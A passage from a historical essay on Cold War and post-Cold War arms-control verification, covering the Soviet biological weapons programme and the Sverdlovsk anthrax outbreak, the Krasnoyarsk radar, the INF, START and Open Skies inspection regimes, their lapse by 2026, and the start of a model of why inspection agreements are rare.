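Inspection would also have been difficult. A vaccine plant and a weapons plant can use much of the same equipment, and the convention allows work for protective and other peaceful purposes. An inspector would have had to judge what the work was for, and satellites could show only the outside of the building. A state that suspected a violation could consult the other party or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Meselson, Kaplan and Mokulsky call the original provisions "very limited". Member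 states later agreed on additions at review conferences.

### A weapons programme in civilian institutes

Leitenberg writes that at the end of 1971 the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of a biological weapons programme that dated from 1928. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, dates the decision to between 1969 and 1971. The records of Nixon's decision are mostly public, but the Soviet ones remain secret, so historians rely heavily on the programme's former employees. Zilinskas thinks one motive came from Soviet biologists, who had fallen behind the West in genetics and used a military argument to get support for their field.

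The programme eventually had 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities. They belonged to the ministries of defence, agriculture and health, and to Biopreparat, which the government created in the 1970s and presented as civilian. At least seven or eight plants were ready to begin large-scale production if a major war seemed near. Even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance to learn how the leadership had made its decisions.

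Soviet scientists had more to read about the American programme. Leitenberg found that nearly every direction of Soviet research after 1972 had a recognisable precursor in American work done before 1969. He also criticised American defence officials for publishing technical reports that the Soviet Union apparently obtained and copied.

### The outbreak at Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million in the Urals that was closed to foreigners. A military microbiology facility, Compound 19, stood in the south of the city. A Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt published the first public report that October. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) reproduces a CIA report from the same month with an émigré's account of 40 to 60 deaths. CIA analysts knew of a suspected weapons institute in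 the city but thought the evidence was too weak to blame the outbreak on illegal storage.

More detailed press reports followed in early 1980. American analysts went back to satellite images and intercepted signals from the previous spring and found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19. The satellites had recorded part of the Soviet response, but analysts recognised its importance only after émigrés told them what to look for.

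Soviet officials said people had eaten contaminated meat. The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against biological weapons, to examine its evidence, and he doubted the American explanation. An American professor who was living in Sverdlovsk that April reported nothing unusual. In 1988 Soviet physicians came to the United States and described 96 cases, 79 of them intestinal, with 64 deaths. The following year, Meselson told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported the Soviet account, which CIA analysts still considered a fabrication.

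Russian officials let Meselson and a team of researchers into the city in June 1992 and again in August 1993. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the team reconstructed the outbreak from gravestones, interviews with relatives and survivors, notes that local pathologists had kept from 42 autopsies, and a government list of the dead drawn up to compensate their families (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, 1994).

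They then mapped where 66 of the patients had probably spent their days in the first week of April. Fifty-seven of these locations were in a strip about 4 kilometres long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Three more patients lived in the strip but worked elsewhere. Five patients who lived and worked in other districts had attended military reserve classes inside the strip. The classes began on Monday 2 April, which helped to narrow down the date of exposure.

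Weather records from the city's airport showed a steady wind along the line of the strip on 2 April, a direction recorded in fewer than 2 per cent of reports for the rest of the month. Six villages where livestock had died of anthrax lay further along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. Contaminated meat would have sickened people wherever it was eaten, so the cases would not be expected to line up with the wind. Soviet officials had blamed the outbreak on the animal deaths, which were real, but the animals had been exposed to the same airborne anthrax as the people.

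The airport records came from an archive in Boulder, Colorado, but the researchers had to go to Sverdlovsk to get the victims' names and ask where each had been.

The study established that anthrax had escaped from the military facility, but not that the facility was violating the convention, which permits defensive research. Meselson and colleagues estimated a release small enough to be consistent with such research, while American weapons experts thought it must have been far larger. Only people who had worked in the programme, or the government that ran it, could settle what the work was for.

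### Defectors and denials

In late October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a leading Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain and began to describe the whole organisation. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) traces Moscow's response through internal Soviet papers. A memorandum of 19 December records a decision to keep the contaminated-meat story about Sverdlovsk. In January 1990 the Foreign Ministry suggested telling Western governments that Sverdlovsk was under investigation and exchanging some information with them. Defence Minister Dmitri Yazov objected that this would contradict every previous Soviet statement, and the Foreign Ministry backed down within a week.

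The American and British ambassadors delivered a joint protest in Moscow. Hoffman dates it to 14 May 1990, while Leitenberg puts it in mid-March. Hoffman's date is more convincing because he has the notes of a Soviet official who received the protest, as well as a memorandum on the subject that Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, received the next day. Over the following year, Western leaders and diplomats raised the matter as many as 15 times. Gorbachev repeatedly denied that the programme existed, although Leitenberg says Politburo documents prove he knew about it. British and American experts visited some of the sites in January 1991 and became more suspicious as a result.

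The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979, told President George Bush in February 1992 that the American accusations were true. That spring he said publicly, "We are still deceiving you, Mr. Bush." In September Russia agreed to give the United States and Britain access to its military biological sites, but the talks on carrying this out ended in 1996 without success. Zilinskas reports that under Vladimir Putin senior officials have again described the Soviet programme as purely defensive.

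### A radar as big as a pyramid

The other major Soviet violation of these years was a radar about 30 storeys high near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on a country's borders, facing outwards, so that neither side could use them to guide a nationwide missile defence. An American satellite photographed the Krasnoyarsk radar under construction in 1983. The Los Angeles Times article *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989) reports that it was more than 465 miles from the nearest border and faced across Soviet territory.

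Soviet diplomats said that the radar would track objects in space. American officials rejected this explanation. By December 1986, Vitaly Katayev, a specialist on the Central Committee staff, had acknowledged in an internal note that the radar contradicted the treaty. In 1988 the United States declared new nuclear arms agreements "impossible" until the Soviet Union dismantled the radar, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*. Construction stopped that October. The Soviet government first offered to turn the site into a space research centre, then agreed to take the radar down.

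On 23 October 1989 Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told the Supreme Soviet that the station, "as big as an Egyptian pyramid", was an open violation of the treaty. He said the country's leaders had needed time to learn the whole truth, and implied that the military had misled them. Katayev's note shows that at least one adviser to the leadership knew almost three years earlier.

Shevardnadze also said that a government should admit its mistakes and correct them. But on 1 August 1990, nine months after conceding one Soviet violation, he denied another when he assured the American secretary of state, James Baker, that the Soviet Union had no biological weapons.

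The radar's size explains much of the difference. Satellite photographs showed where it stood and which way it faced, and the treaty's rule depended on those two facts. The biological convention's rule depended on the purpose of work inside ordinary buildings. Washington could delay a strategic arms treaty over the radar because Moscow could not deny that the radar existed. On biological weapons, Washington had a defector's word and protested in private.

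The radar was also unfinished and had never operated, so Moscow lost less by giving it up than it would have lost by closing dozens of working institutes. Even with a building that large, it took six years of argument after the violation was detected to get Moscow to admit it.

### Whether an unverified promise binds an open society more

The Soviet biological programme is good evidence for the common argument that agreements without verification mainly restrain open societies. In an open society, a secret weapons programme needs money from the legislature, its employees may talk to reporters, and its opponents can go to court. The government may therefore have to keep its promise even if no foreigner checks. A closed government can break the same promise with much less risk.

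Senator Malcolm Wallop, a Republican from Wyoming, made a related argument in a 1983 article that the national security adviser recommended to Reagan. In the article, which is in the Reagan Library's *Soviet Arms Control Compliance and US Policy* (1983), he claimed that democracies embrace arms control because they fear war and that dictatorships exploit it to prepare for war. Drawing on a 1961 essay by the strategist Fred Iklé, Wallop based his argument on the incentives of elected leaders rather than on the press or the courts. He argued that these leaders avoid accusing a violator because their evidence may not convince the public, an accusation commits them to an expensive response, and there is always some negotiation that it might upset.

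For years, the Reagan administration loudly accused the Soviet Union of violating the convention. But Wallop was right that accusations would lead to little, since the United States stayed in the convention and did not revive its own biological weapons programme.

American conduct partly supports the argument about domestic restraint. After Nixon's renunciation, CIA employees kept a small store of toxins that they should have destroyed. The agency discovered it in 1975, and a Senate committee under Frank Church held public hearings on it that September. In 1985 Reagan's officials announced a new interpretation of the ABM Treaty that would have allowed more testing of missile defences in space, but Congress refused to pay for tests that went beyond the traditional interpretation. The courts did much less to restrain presidents, and a federal judge dismissed the case that members of the House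 brought in 2002 to stop the American withdrawal from the treaty.

None of these checks exposed a smaller American secret. From 1965 the FBI and the Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon ended the offensive programme in November 1969, this included claims that the United States was secretly continuing it. One channel was Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer working for the Americans. *Polyakov's Run* (Garthoff, 2000) described his role three decades later. The National Security Council and the CIA learned of these claims only in early 1971, and the operation ended by the middle of the year. A few officials had contradicted the president's policy for more than a year without his security staff knowing, but hiding 40 or 50 facilities from Congress and the press for two decades would have been much harder.

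Historians disagree about whether the deception helped cause the Soviet expansion. In their 2012 history of the programme, Leitenberg and Zilinskas called it "a horrendous mistake". The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* reports their view that it may have reinforced an existing Soviet belief that the Americans had never stopped their own programme. In 2014, Leitenberg told Congress that his interviews with former Soviet officials and scientists had convinced him the deception made no difference. He also noted that Central Committee papers never mention it, but those papers date from 1986 to 1992, and the leadership decided on the expansion around 1971, soon after the false messages.

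If Soviet leaders did believe the messages, American openness had failed to reassure them. Newspapers could report that the Army was destroying its stocks, but they could not prove that no secret laboratory remained, and Soviet officials who used cover stories themselves had reason to suspect one. Leitenberg found that Soviet intelligence never located an American offensive programme between 1971 and 1992. Inspectors could have given Moscow better evidence that no such programme existed, so the United States also lost by agreeing to a ban without inspections.

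American accusations could also be wrong. In September 1981 Secretary of State Alexander Haig accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using toxins in Southeast Asia, where refugees had described a "yellow rain" from aircraft. In a February 1982 estimate, the CIA judged that toxin attacks best explained the evidence and reported thousands of deaths. Other laboratories could not confirm the early findings of toxins, and Meselson and other scientists argued that the yellow spots were bee droppings. Investigators never substantiated the accusation, though the American government has not formally withdrawn it.

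Wampler and Blanton suggest that the weakness of this case made Meselson more doubtful about Sverdlovsk, where the same agencies turned out to be right. Because there were no inspectors to send to either place, outsiders had to judge both accusations largely by how much they trusted American intelligence. The freedom to challenge the government helped expose the weak case, but it also allowed a respected scientist to lend support to the Soviet story about the meat.

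Member states began negotiating a verification protocol to the convention in 1995. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. American officials said the proposed inspections would not catch a determined violator and could expose defensive research and companies' trade secrets.

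## On-site inspection accepted and then lost, 1985–2026

The Soviet government admitted American inspectors to its missile bases and let them live beside a missile factory while its officials were still denying that the country had a biological weapons programme. Within three years of becoming head of the Communist Party in March 1985, Mikhail Gorbachev had accepted the kind of on-site inspection that his predecessors had refused for four decades. In 1963 Khrushchev had refused to go from three inspections a year to seven. The treaty that Gorbachev and President Ronald Reagan signed in December 1987 allowed each country to make 20 short-notice inspections a year and keep up to 30 inspectors at one of the other's factories.

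### Secrecy as a shield for officials

*Glasnost and Secrecy in the Soviet Military* (Tsypkin 1990), a study for the US Defense Department, traces Gorbachev's campaign for openness to November 1985, when he asked the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, for more objective information and more room for public criticism. The following April, a reactor exploded at Chernobyl. Officials tried to hide the disaster, and their silence led to wild rumours, disorderly evacuations and damage to Gorbachev's reputation. The government then allowed a partly truthful account and let in Western experts and journalists.

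In September 1988 Vladimir Rubanov, a department head in a KGB research institute, attacked the Soviet "cult of secrecy" in the Communist Party's theoretical journal. He argued that secrecy protected a bureaucracy that no democratic institution restrained, and that the lack of information about Soviet forces helped Western opponents of disarmament. The Soviet press later disclosed that ministries decided what was secret, usually on the advice of junior managers, that they mostly ignored the rules for declassifying old information, and that nobody was responsible for the policy as a whole.

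The armed forces had their own reasons for secrecy. In the 1930s Stalin's police had accused tens of thousands of officers of spying, and later generations learned to protect themselves by disclosing nothing. Tsypkin adds that secrecy hid mismanagement, favouritism in promotions, and the gap in living standards between the high command and most officers. Coe and Vaynman find from memoirs and accounts of Politburo meetings that the political leaders concluded the military was resisting inspection mainly to conceal waste and incompetence. They thought inspectors might embarrass the generals but would hardly affect the balance of power.

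In the 1950s, secrecy protected Soviet airfields from attack and hid a shortage of missiles. By 1985, American satellites had located the Soviet silos, and the shortage was over. Protecting officials was therefore a larger part of what secrecy still did.

This explanation relies partly on politicians who had an interest in blaming generals, and Rubanov published his article only after the 1987 treaty. Gorbachev also had other motives. He wanted economic cooperation with the West, which he could not expect while Soviet forces looked so threatening. American missiles had been arriving in western Europe since 1983, and Tsypkin notes that they endangered Soviet command centres and the leaders themselves, so a treaty removing them was worth some embarrassment to the army.

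The army was also in a poor position to object. In May 1987 a young West German flew a small Cessna through Soviet air defences and landed next to Red Square. Gorbachev dismissed the defence minister within days.

### Stockholm, 1986

Soviet diplomats first accepted inspection on Soviet territory at a conference in Stockholm, where 35 states were discussing ways to make a surprise attack in Europe less likely. On 29 August 1986 Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the Soviet General Staff, came to the conference to announce the change. His presence made it harder for other officers to claim that civilians had imposed it.

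The agreement of September 1986 required states to announce exercises at least 42 days ahead, generally if they involved at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks, and to invite foreign observers if at least 17,000 troops took part. A government that doubted whether another was following these rules could demand an inspection, and the host could not refuse. A team of up to four inspectors could enter the country within 36 hours of the request and then had 48 hours to examine the area from the ground, the air or both.

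No state had to accept more than three inspections a year, or more than one from the same state. Inspectors could not enter military installations, ships or other restricted places. They could see whether an army was gathering in the open, which was roughly what the Soviet control posts of 1955 would have shown, but they learned little about permanent targets. American officers carried out the first such inspection of a Soviet exercise near Minsk in August 1987.

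### The limits of military glasnost

Gorbachev's policy of openness, glasnost, went less far in the armed forces than elsewhere. In 1989 officer cadets received a handbook telling them not to speak to strangers when on leave. The General Staff kept its own censorship department, whose chief said it was easier to say what could not be published than what could. The head of the military mapping service opposed releasing detailed maps, and even some eighteenth-century maps. In May 1989 the Defence Ministry's newspaper ran an article titled "Perestroika, Glasnost ... Espionage", which treated inspections under the 1987 treaty as an opportunity for American intelligence.

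Official figures could also mislead. The Defence Ministry left civilian employees out of its count of Soviet forces in Germany because, it said, they had no military training, but Tsypkin reports that such training was compulsory for all of them. The defence budget published in 1989 omitted the cost of training teenagers before conscription and reserve officers at hundreds of colleges. The value of a data exchange therefore depends on its definitions, since inspectors who count soldiers at a base may not discover whom those definitions exclude.

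The Soviet government invited Americans to some military sites that no treaty covered. In July 1989 congressmen and scientists visited the Sary Shagan proving ground to see a laser that the Pentagon had suggested might damage American satellites. They found a relatively primitive device with outdated computers. Their hosts would not say exactly when it had been built, or show them other installations in the area. Soviet officials also rejected a request to see a laser site near Dushanbe that worried the Americans more. Another group toured a command post for the SS-11, a missile being phased out, but could not learn how many missiles were in the surrounding field.

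Tsypkin concluded that the visitors mainly saw equipment whose general features American intelligence had already described publicly. He warned against judging Soviet weapons by their shabby appearance, since Soviet engineers often built capable systems from inferior parts. Still, the laser visit was a change from Khrushchev's boasts about his missiles, because Gorbachev's officials were showing weakness to make Americans less afraid.

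### Washington reconsiders its own proposal

The 1987 treaty covered intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF), above all the Soviet SS-20 missile, which carried three warheads and could reach any part of western Europe. NATO responded to the SS-20 from 1983 by deploying American Pershing II ballistic missiles and ground-launched cruise missiles in Europe. Satellites could count fixed silos for SALT, but the SS-20's mobile launcher could move at night between photographs.

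In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States called for "anytime anywhere" inspections of nearly any site connected with missiles. Soviet officials answered that inspectors would use this access to "discover the strengths, weaknesses, and vital characteristics of Soviet weapons". The objection was reasonable because inspectors looking for banned missiles could also see permitted ones if the same factory made both. The Soviet delegation left the talks in November 1983, when the first American missiles arrived, and returned in 1985.

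American officials could support almost unlimited inspection while Moscow was refusing it. In 1987 Soviet negotiators began to accept intrusive inspection and asked for similar access to American bases in Europe and to private contractors' plants. Washington now had to consider what Soviet inspectors would see, and Coe and Vaynman list stealth technology, radar and industrial processes among the secrets at risk. Even outside experts who usually supported arms control worried about "Soviets crawling around our most sensitive production facilities". The CIA recommended no inspections at all. Inspecting private plants also raised a legal problem that the Soviet government did not have, because the American constitution protects companies from unreasonable searches.

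The Reagan administration gave up the demand for general access in August 1987. Gorbachev had agreed in July to eliminate the missiles in Asia as well as Europe, which gave the administration a justification. A complete ban is easier to check than a ceiling, as Perry had argued about mobile ICBMs. But a hidden stockpile is just as hard to find under a ban, so the new terms do not fully explain the decision. The United States also found its own offer less attractive once the Soviet Union seemed ready to accept it, as it had with the troop ceiling it proposed in 1952.

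The two governments went on arguing about inspection in the last stages of the talks, after they had settled which missiles to destroy.

### Inspection by list

Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987. It banned all ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By mid-1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

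Each government declared how many missiles it had and where it kept them. Inspectors then had five kinds of access.

| Inspection | When | What inspectors checked |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | July and August 1988 | Declared numbers at the listed sites |
| Elimination | Until mid-1991 | Destruction of missiles and launchers |
| Close-out | When a site stopped its banned activity | That the missiles and equipment had gone |
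| Short-notice | 20 a year for 3 years, 15 a year for 5, then 10 a year for 5 | That the missiles had not returned to listed sites |
| Portal monitoring | Continuously, for up to 13 years | Large objects leaving one factory |

The short-notice quota gave each side 185 visits over 13 years: 20 a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five, and 10 a year for the last five. A team named the site only after arriving in the country, and the host then had nine hours to take the inspectors there. Inspectors could choose among the listed bases and support sites, but could not use these visits to enter missile factories.

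Equal rules again revealed more about the closed country than the open one. In the first two months, American teams inspected more than 100 Soviet sites, while Soviet teams inspected about 30 American sites in the United States and Europe. But the missiles at these sites were soon to be eliminated, so a list of their bases was of little use for planning an attack. Satellites had also already photographed many of the bases. Tsypkin thought the treaty gave away few important Soviet secrets, and that Soviet officials probably worried more about contact between their personnel and the Americans, and about losing the freedom to run defence plants as they liked.

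Inspectors could visit only declared sites, so they could miss missiles kept elsewhere. In 1990 East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria turned out to have dozens of SS-23s, a Soviet missile that the treaty banned. American inspectors had not found them because nobody had listed the bases. The missiles became known after Communist rule collapsed in eastern Europe and the new governments became more open. Moscow said it had transferred them before the treaty and so did not have to declare them. American officials accused Moscow of negotiating in bad faith.

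### Votkinsk and Magna

Portal monitoring means permanent inspection of what leaves a factory gate, without general access to the factory. American inspectors went to Votkinsk, where a plant that had assembled the SS-20 was now assembling the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that the treaty allowed. The first stages of the two missiles looked alike from outside, and both missiles travelled in closed canisters. Without a check at the gate, the plant could have kept making SS-20s and shipped them as SS-25s.

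The Americans could patrol the plant's perimeter and monitor its exits. They measured vehicles and could look inside any large enough to carry a banned missile. When a canister came out, they checked its dimensions and weight against the declared figures. They could also have a limited number of canisters opened each year to see the missile inside. They had no right to enter the workshops or watch assembly.

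For the remaining canisters, the inspectors used CargoScan, an X-ray system that imaged only the part of the missile around the second stage, where the SS-20 and SS-25 differed in size. As Coe and Vaynman explain, the sensor had to show whether the missile was of the banned type without revealing technical details of the permitted one. A complete X-ray would also have identified the missile, but it would have shown American engineers how the Soviet Union built its newest mobile ICBM.

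The two sides still had to agree on how to operate CargoScan. In March 1990, before they had settled the procedures, the plant shipped several missiles, and the United States protested that it could no longer be sure what the canisters held. Negotiators resolved the dispute within weeks. A sensor designed to protect secrets is useful only if the host cannot move the object before the inspectors have scanned it.

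Inspectors used a different instrument at former SS-20 bases where the Soviet Union had stationed SS-25s. It measured the neutrons coming from a closed missile canister. The SS-20's three warheads produced a different pattern from the SS-25's single one, so inspectors could tell the missiles apart without seeing a warhead.

The treaty also let the Soviet Union monitor an American factory. Each side could monitor a plant where the other assembled missiles with stages resembling banned ones. If the other side had no such plant, inspectors could monitor an agreed plant that had formerly produced banned missiles. The United States had no such plant, so Soviet inspectors went to Magna, Utah, near Salt Lake City, where the Hercules company had made rocket motors for the Pershing II.

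Each country accepted foreign inspectors at the gate of one plant, but the Americans watched a current ICBM production line while the Soviet team mostly confirmed that an old production line had not restarted. Moscow accepted this inequality because it had secured the removal of the Pershings and because the monitoring did not expose the SS-25's design. The United States accepted Soviet officials at a private defence plant, but only at one it had chosen carefully.

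American planners knew this scheme could miss some violations. The Soviet Union might build missiles at an undeclared factory, which nobody had the right to inspect. But a usable missile force also needs launchers, trained crews and test flights, which satellites and other national technical means might detect. The inspections made cheating slower and more expensive, especially at the plant best equipped to do it.

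### START and New START

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) applied many of these methods to long-range weapons. Gorbachev and President George Bush signed it in July 1991, and it was in force from December 1994 to December 2009. It limited each side to 1,600 strategic missiles and bombers, carrying at most 6,000 warheads under the treaty's counting rules.

Under SALT II the Soviet Union had declared only totals. START required each government to give the locations of its strategic weapons, supply diagrams of its bases, and update the data every six months. Inspectors could visit listed sites under about a dozen procedures, and American monitors stayed at Votkinsk. Each party also had to display certain mobile missiles in the open when the other requested it, which let the other see more with its own satellites without sending inspectors.

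The treaty also addressed two disputes left over from the 1970s. With limited exceptions, it banned the encryption of telemetry from missile tests and required each side to give the other its telemetry recordings. It also allowed up to ten inspections a year to confirm that a missile carried no more warheads than were allowed for its type. The host could cover the warheads before inspectors looked at the front of the missile, so the inspectors could count them without seeing their designs. Perry had doubted in 1977 that the United States would ever let Soviet inspectors look under its nose cones, but the covers made this less risky.

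New START, which Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed in April 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It allowed 18 on-site inspections a year. At a missile base, inspectors chose a missile and compared the number of warheads on it with the number the host had just declared. The parties also exchanged data twice a year and notified each other when they moved or changed weapons.

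American monitors did not return to Votkinsk. Russian officials considered monitoring there unequal because Russia was still building new missiles and had no similar post at an American production line. Soviet officials had tolerated a similar imbalance in 1987 in return for the removal of the American Pershing missiles, but in 2010 the United States had nothing comparable to offer.

### Open skies by consent

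In May 1989 Bush revived Eisenhower's proposal for mutual aerial observation, this time for the members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact. Foreign Minister Shevardnadze supported it in general terms, but at the talks in 1990 Soviet negotiators still wanted to keep some areas closed to flights. They became more flexible after hardliners failed to overthrow Gorbachev in August 1991. Twenty-five states, including Russia, signed the Open Skies Treaty in Helsinki on 24 March 1992. It entered into force ten years later, and 34 states eventually belonged to it.

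Each member had to accept a quota of flights that depended mainly on its size. The United States had to accept up to 42 a year, as did Russia and Belarus together, while Portugal had to accept up to two. A state could not fly more missions than it had to accept. The observing state gave at least 72 hours' notice of its arrival and then agreed a route with the host, whose officials flew on the aircraft. The host could change the route for air safety but not to protect a military secret.

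The treaty restricted the sensors rather than the places they could observe. Cameras could resolve objects no smaller than 30 centimetres, which is enough to tell a tank from a lorry but not to study a vehicle's equipment. The limits were 50 centimetres for infrared sensors and three metres for radar. Experts from other member states could examine each aircraft and its instruments before approving them. Any member could buy a copy of the images from any flight.

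These terms answered several Soviet objections of 1955. Flights would cover American allies as well as the United States, and every government would have access to the pictures. The limits on resolution reduced what observers could learn beyond general military activity. The United States had also already mapped Soviet airfields through three decades of satellite photography, so the flights would no longer give away their locations.

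### A complaint from the open country

American officials later argued that Russia had come to learn more from each flight than the United States did, even though the United States was the more open country. In 2016 Vincent Stewart, the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told Congress that the flights gave Russia valuable information on American infrastructure, bases and ports. The United States had better satellites and could obtain most of what it needed without the treaty.

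Russia may have gained some details from its flights over the United States, because an aircraft can fly below clouds or approach a site at a time and angle that suit its crew. But by then companies were selling satellite pictures with a resolution close to the 30 centimetres allowed by the Open Skies Treaty, and American maps and infrastructure data were widely available. The United States also flew about 200 missions over Russia between 2002 and 2019, compared with about 70 Russian missions over the United States. American officials never published enough evidence for outsiders to judge how much intelligence Russia gained.

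They had a clearer case that Russia was not complying. Russia limited the length of flights over Kaliningrad, its territory between Poland and Lithuania, and kept aircraft away from part of its border with Georgia. In 2019 it refused a flight over a large military exercise. The United States cited these restrictions when it gave notice of withdrawal in May 2020.

The United States' European allies accepted much of its complaint about compliance but wanted to stay in the treaty and resolve it there. Most had few or no reconnaissance satellites, and the flights gave them pictures of their own. The images were unclassified, so governments could discuss them openly without revealing what an intelligence satellite could see. In December 2018, after Russia had seized three Ukrainian naval vessels, the United States and several allies made a special flight over Ukraine to show support. Ten European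 foreign ministries said in May 2020 that they regretted the American decision to withdraw and still considered the treaty useful.

Their answer showed that the benefits to allies should count too, but not that the United States was gaining as much from Russian territory as Russia was from American territory. A government with excellent satellites might reasonably accept a small intelligence loss to help its partners, but the Trump administration did not think this worthwhile.

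The United States left the Open Skies Treaty on 22 November 2020. Image sharing between members, which had attracted smaller states to the treaty, then became Russia's reason to leave. Russia asked the remaining members to promise not to share images of its territory with the United States, failed to get the guarantees it wanted, and left in December 2021.

### The inspections end before the treaties

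The INF inspections ended in 2001, after 13 years. Tsypkin had pointed out in 1990 that this was roughly how long the Soviet Union took to develop a major weapon. His example was the aircraft carrier *Tbilisi*, which began trials 13 years after the decision to build it. He warned that American inspectors would no longer be there when the next generation of missiles reached the assembly line.

In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile banned by the INF Treaty, which American officials later identified as the 9M729. Russia acknowledged the missile but said that its range was below 500 kilometres. In January 2019 Russian officers displayed what they said was its canister to journalists and foreign attachés. American officials stayed away, saying correctly that a static display could not establish the missile's range, which depends on its fuel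 and engine as well as its size. By then the treaty no longer provided for any inspections, though permanent inspection might not have settled the dispute either. The United States withdrew from the treaty on 2 August 2019.

Inspections under New START continued until March 2020, when both governments suspended them because of the coronavirus pandemic. The two governments extended the treaty, which was due to expire in February 2021, by five years. In August 2022 the United States wanted to resume inspections, and Russia refused. Russian officials said sanctions, visa rules and closed airspace made it harder for their inspectors to reach American bases than for Americans to reach theirs. The State Department replied that Russian inspectors could still travel. Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty in February 2023, although his government said it would keep to the numerical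 limits. The United States stopped sharing most of its own data later that year.

The last treaty limits on the two largest arsenals expired on 5 February 2026, almost six years after the last inspection. Associated Press' *Trump raised a potential nuclear deal between the U.S., Russia and China* (2026) exaggerates slightly in calling this the first time in more than half a century that neither arsenal had a cap, because Reagan abandoned the SALT limits in 1986 and START did not enter into force until 1994. But in those years the two governments were negotiating cuts and building an inspection system, whereas in 2026 they had neither a treaty nor regular talks.

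### 2026

Russia offered to keep New START's limits for another year if the United States did the same. According to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), Washington was not interested and said it wanted a better agreement that included China. In November Russia and its allies in the Collective Security Treaty Organization formally expressed regret that the offer had failed, the state agency Sputnik reported. Such an informal promise would have preserved the limits but would not by itself have brought back inspectors.

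The two governments also disagreed about who was delaying negotiations. Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* reports that the United States had given Russia, China and the other recognised nuclear powers detailed proposals for first steps. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said talks should have begun "yesterday" and would take a long time, according to DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026). Both accounts can be accurate, because the United States could have sent proposals without negotiations having begun.

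Adding more countries would make verification harder. VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm* reports Peskov's view that future talks could not ignore the British and French arsenals. But in March, President Emmanuel Macron had said that France would no longer publish the size of its nuclear stockpile. France, though an open society, was now withholding one of the figures an arms agreement would have to start from.

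Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the first summit of the three countries' leaders. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives the full text of their joint statement, which has four points. The first three cover United Nations reform, petroleum production and the International Criminal Court. In the fourth, the leaders repeat that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation.

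The declaration contains no limit on weapons, no data exchange and no inspections. Its statement about nuclear war repeats words that Reagan and Gorbachev agreed on in 1985. The White House's *P5 Statement on Preventing Nuclear War and Avoiding Arms Races* (2022) contains the same pledge by the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France, and Russia invaded Ukraine the month after it was issued. The promise of a dialogue was new for the United States, Russia and China, but the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that they set out no steps towards limits.

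China had less reason than the other two powers to accept equal ceilings. Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) puts China's arsenal at more than 600 warheads, compared with more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia. Beijing has long said the two larger powers must make deep cuts first. Xi's published statement in Shenzhen did not repeat this condition, which might be a sign of flexibility. But on the same morning Trump told Fox News that when he asked the Chinese to stop building weapons, they asked whether he would cut his own by 2,000. Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* reports that Xi also proposed regular high-level exchanges and a way for the three powers to communicate in a crisis.

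China and the United States had last met formally on nuclear arms control in November 2023, after which China declined to continue because of American arms transfers to Taiwan. During 2026 their officials met quietly at international gatherings to discuss an American allegation that China had resumed nuclear testing. In December 2026 no agreement gave American, Russian or Chinese inspectors access to one another's nuclear forces, and each government again had to rely on its own satellites and spies.

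## A theory of why inspection agreements are rare

The United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) inspected each other's nuclear bases only between 1988 and 2020. Before then, most agreements limited only what satellites and other remote instruments could detect. In 2019, the American political scientists Coe and Vaynman published a mathematical model that offers a general explanation for this pattern. They tested it on the Cold War, the years between the world wars, and Iraq after 1990.

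Coe and Vaynman argue that the obstacle to inspections is that inspectors may learn collateral information that helps their own government in a later conflict. Access that proves compliance may therefore be too dangerous to grant, a problem they call the transparency–security trade-off. Their theory addresses why rivals enter expensive arms races when they could save the money by negotiating the outcome the race would have produced. The usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat in secret, but this does not explain why governments do not prove their compliance by admitting inspectors.

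### The two states

In the model, one state, the arming state, may build a new weapon, and the other, the monitor, tries to find out whether it is. The two states also divide something they both want, such as territory or influence, and renegotiate the division in every period. The monitor either offers a division or takes a costly action, such as a war, limited strikes, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. The arming state decides whether to admit inspectors, accepts or rejects the offer, and then decides whether to spend money on the weapon. If its effort fails, it can try again in the next period, but the monitor may have detected the attempt.

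The table explains the symbols, in slightly simplified notation, with invented values for an illustration.

| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
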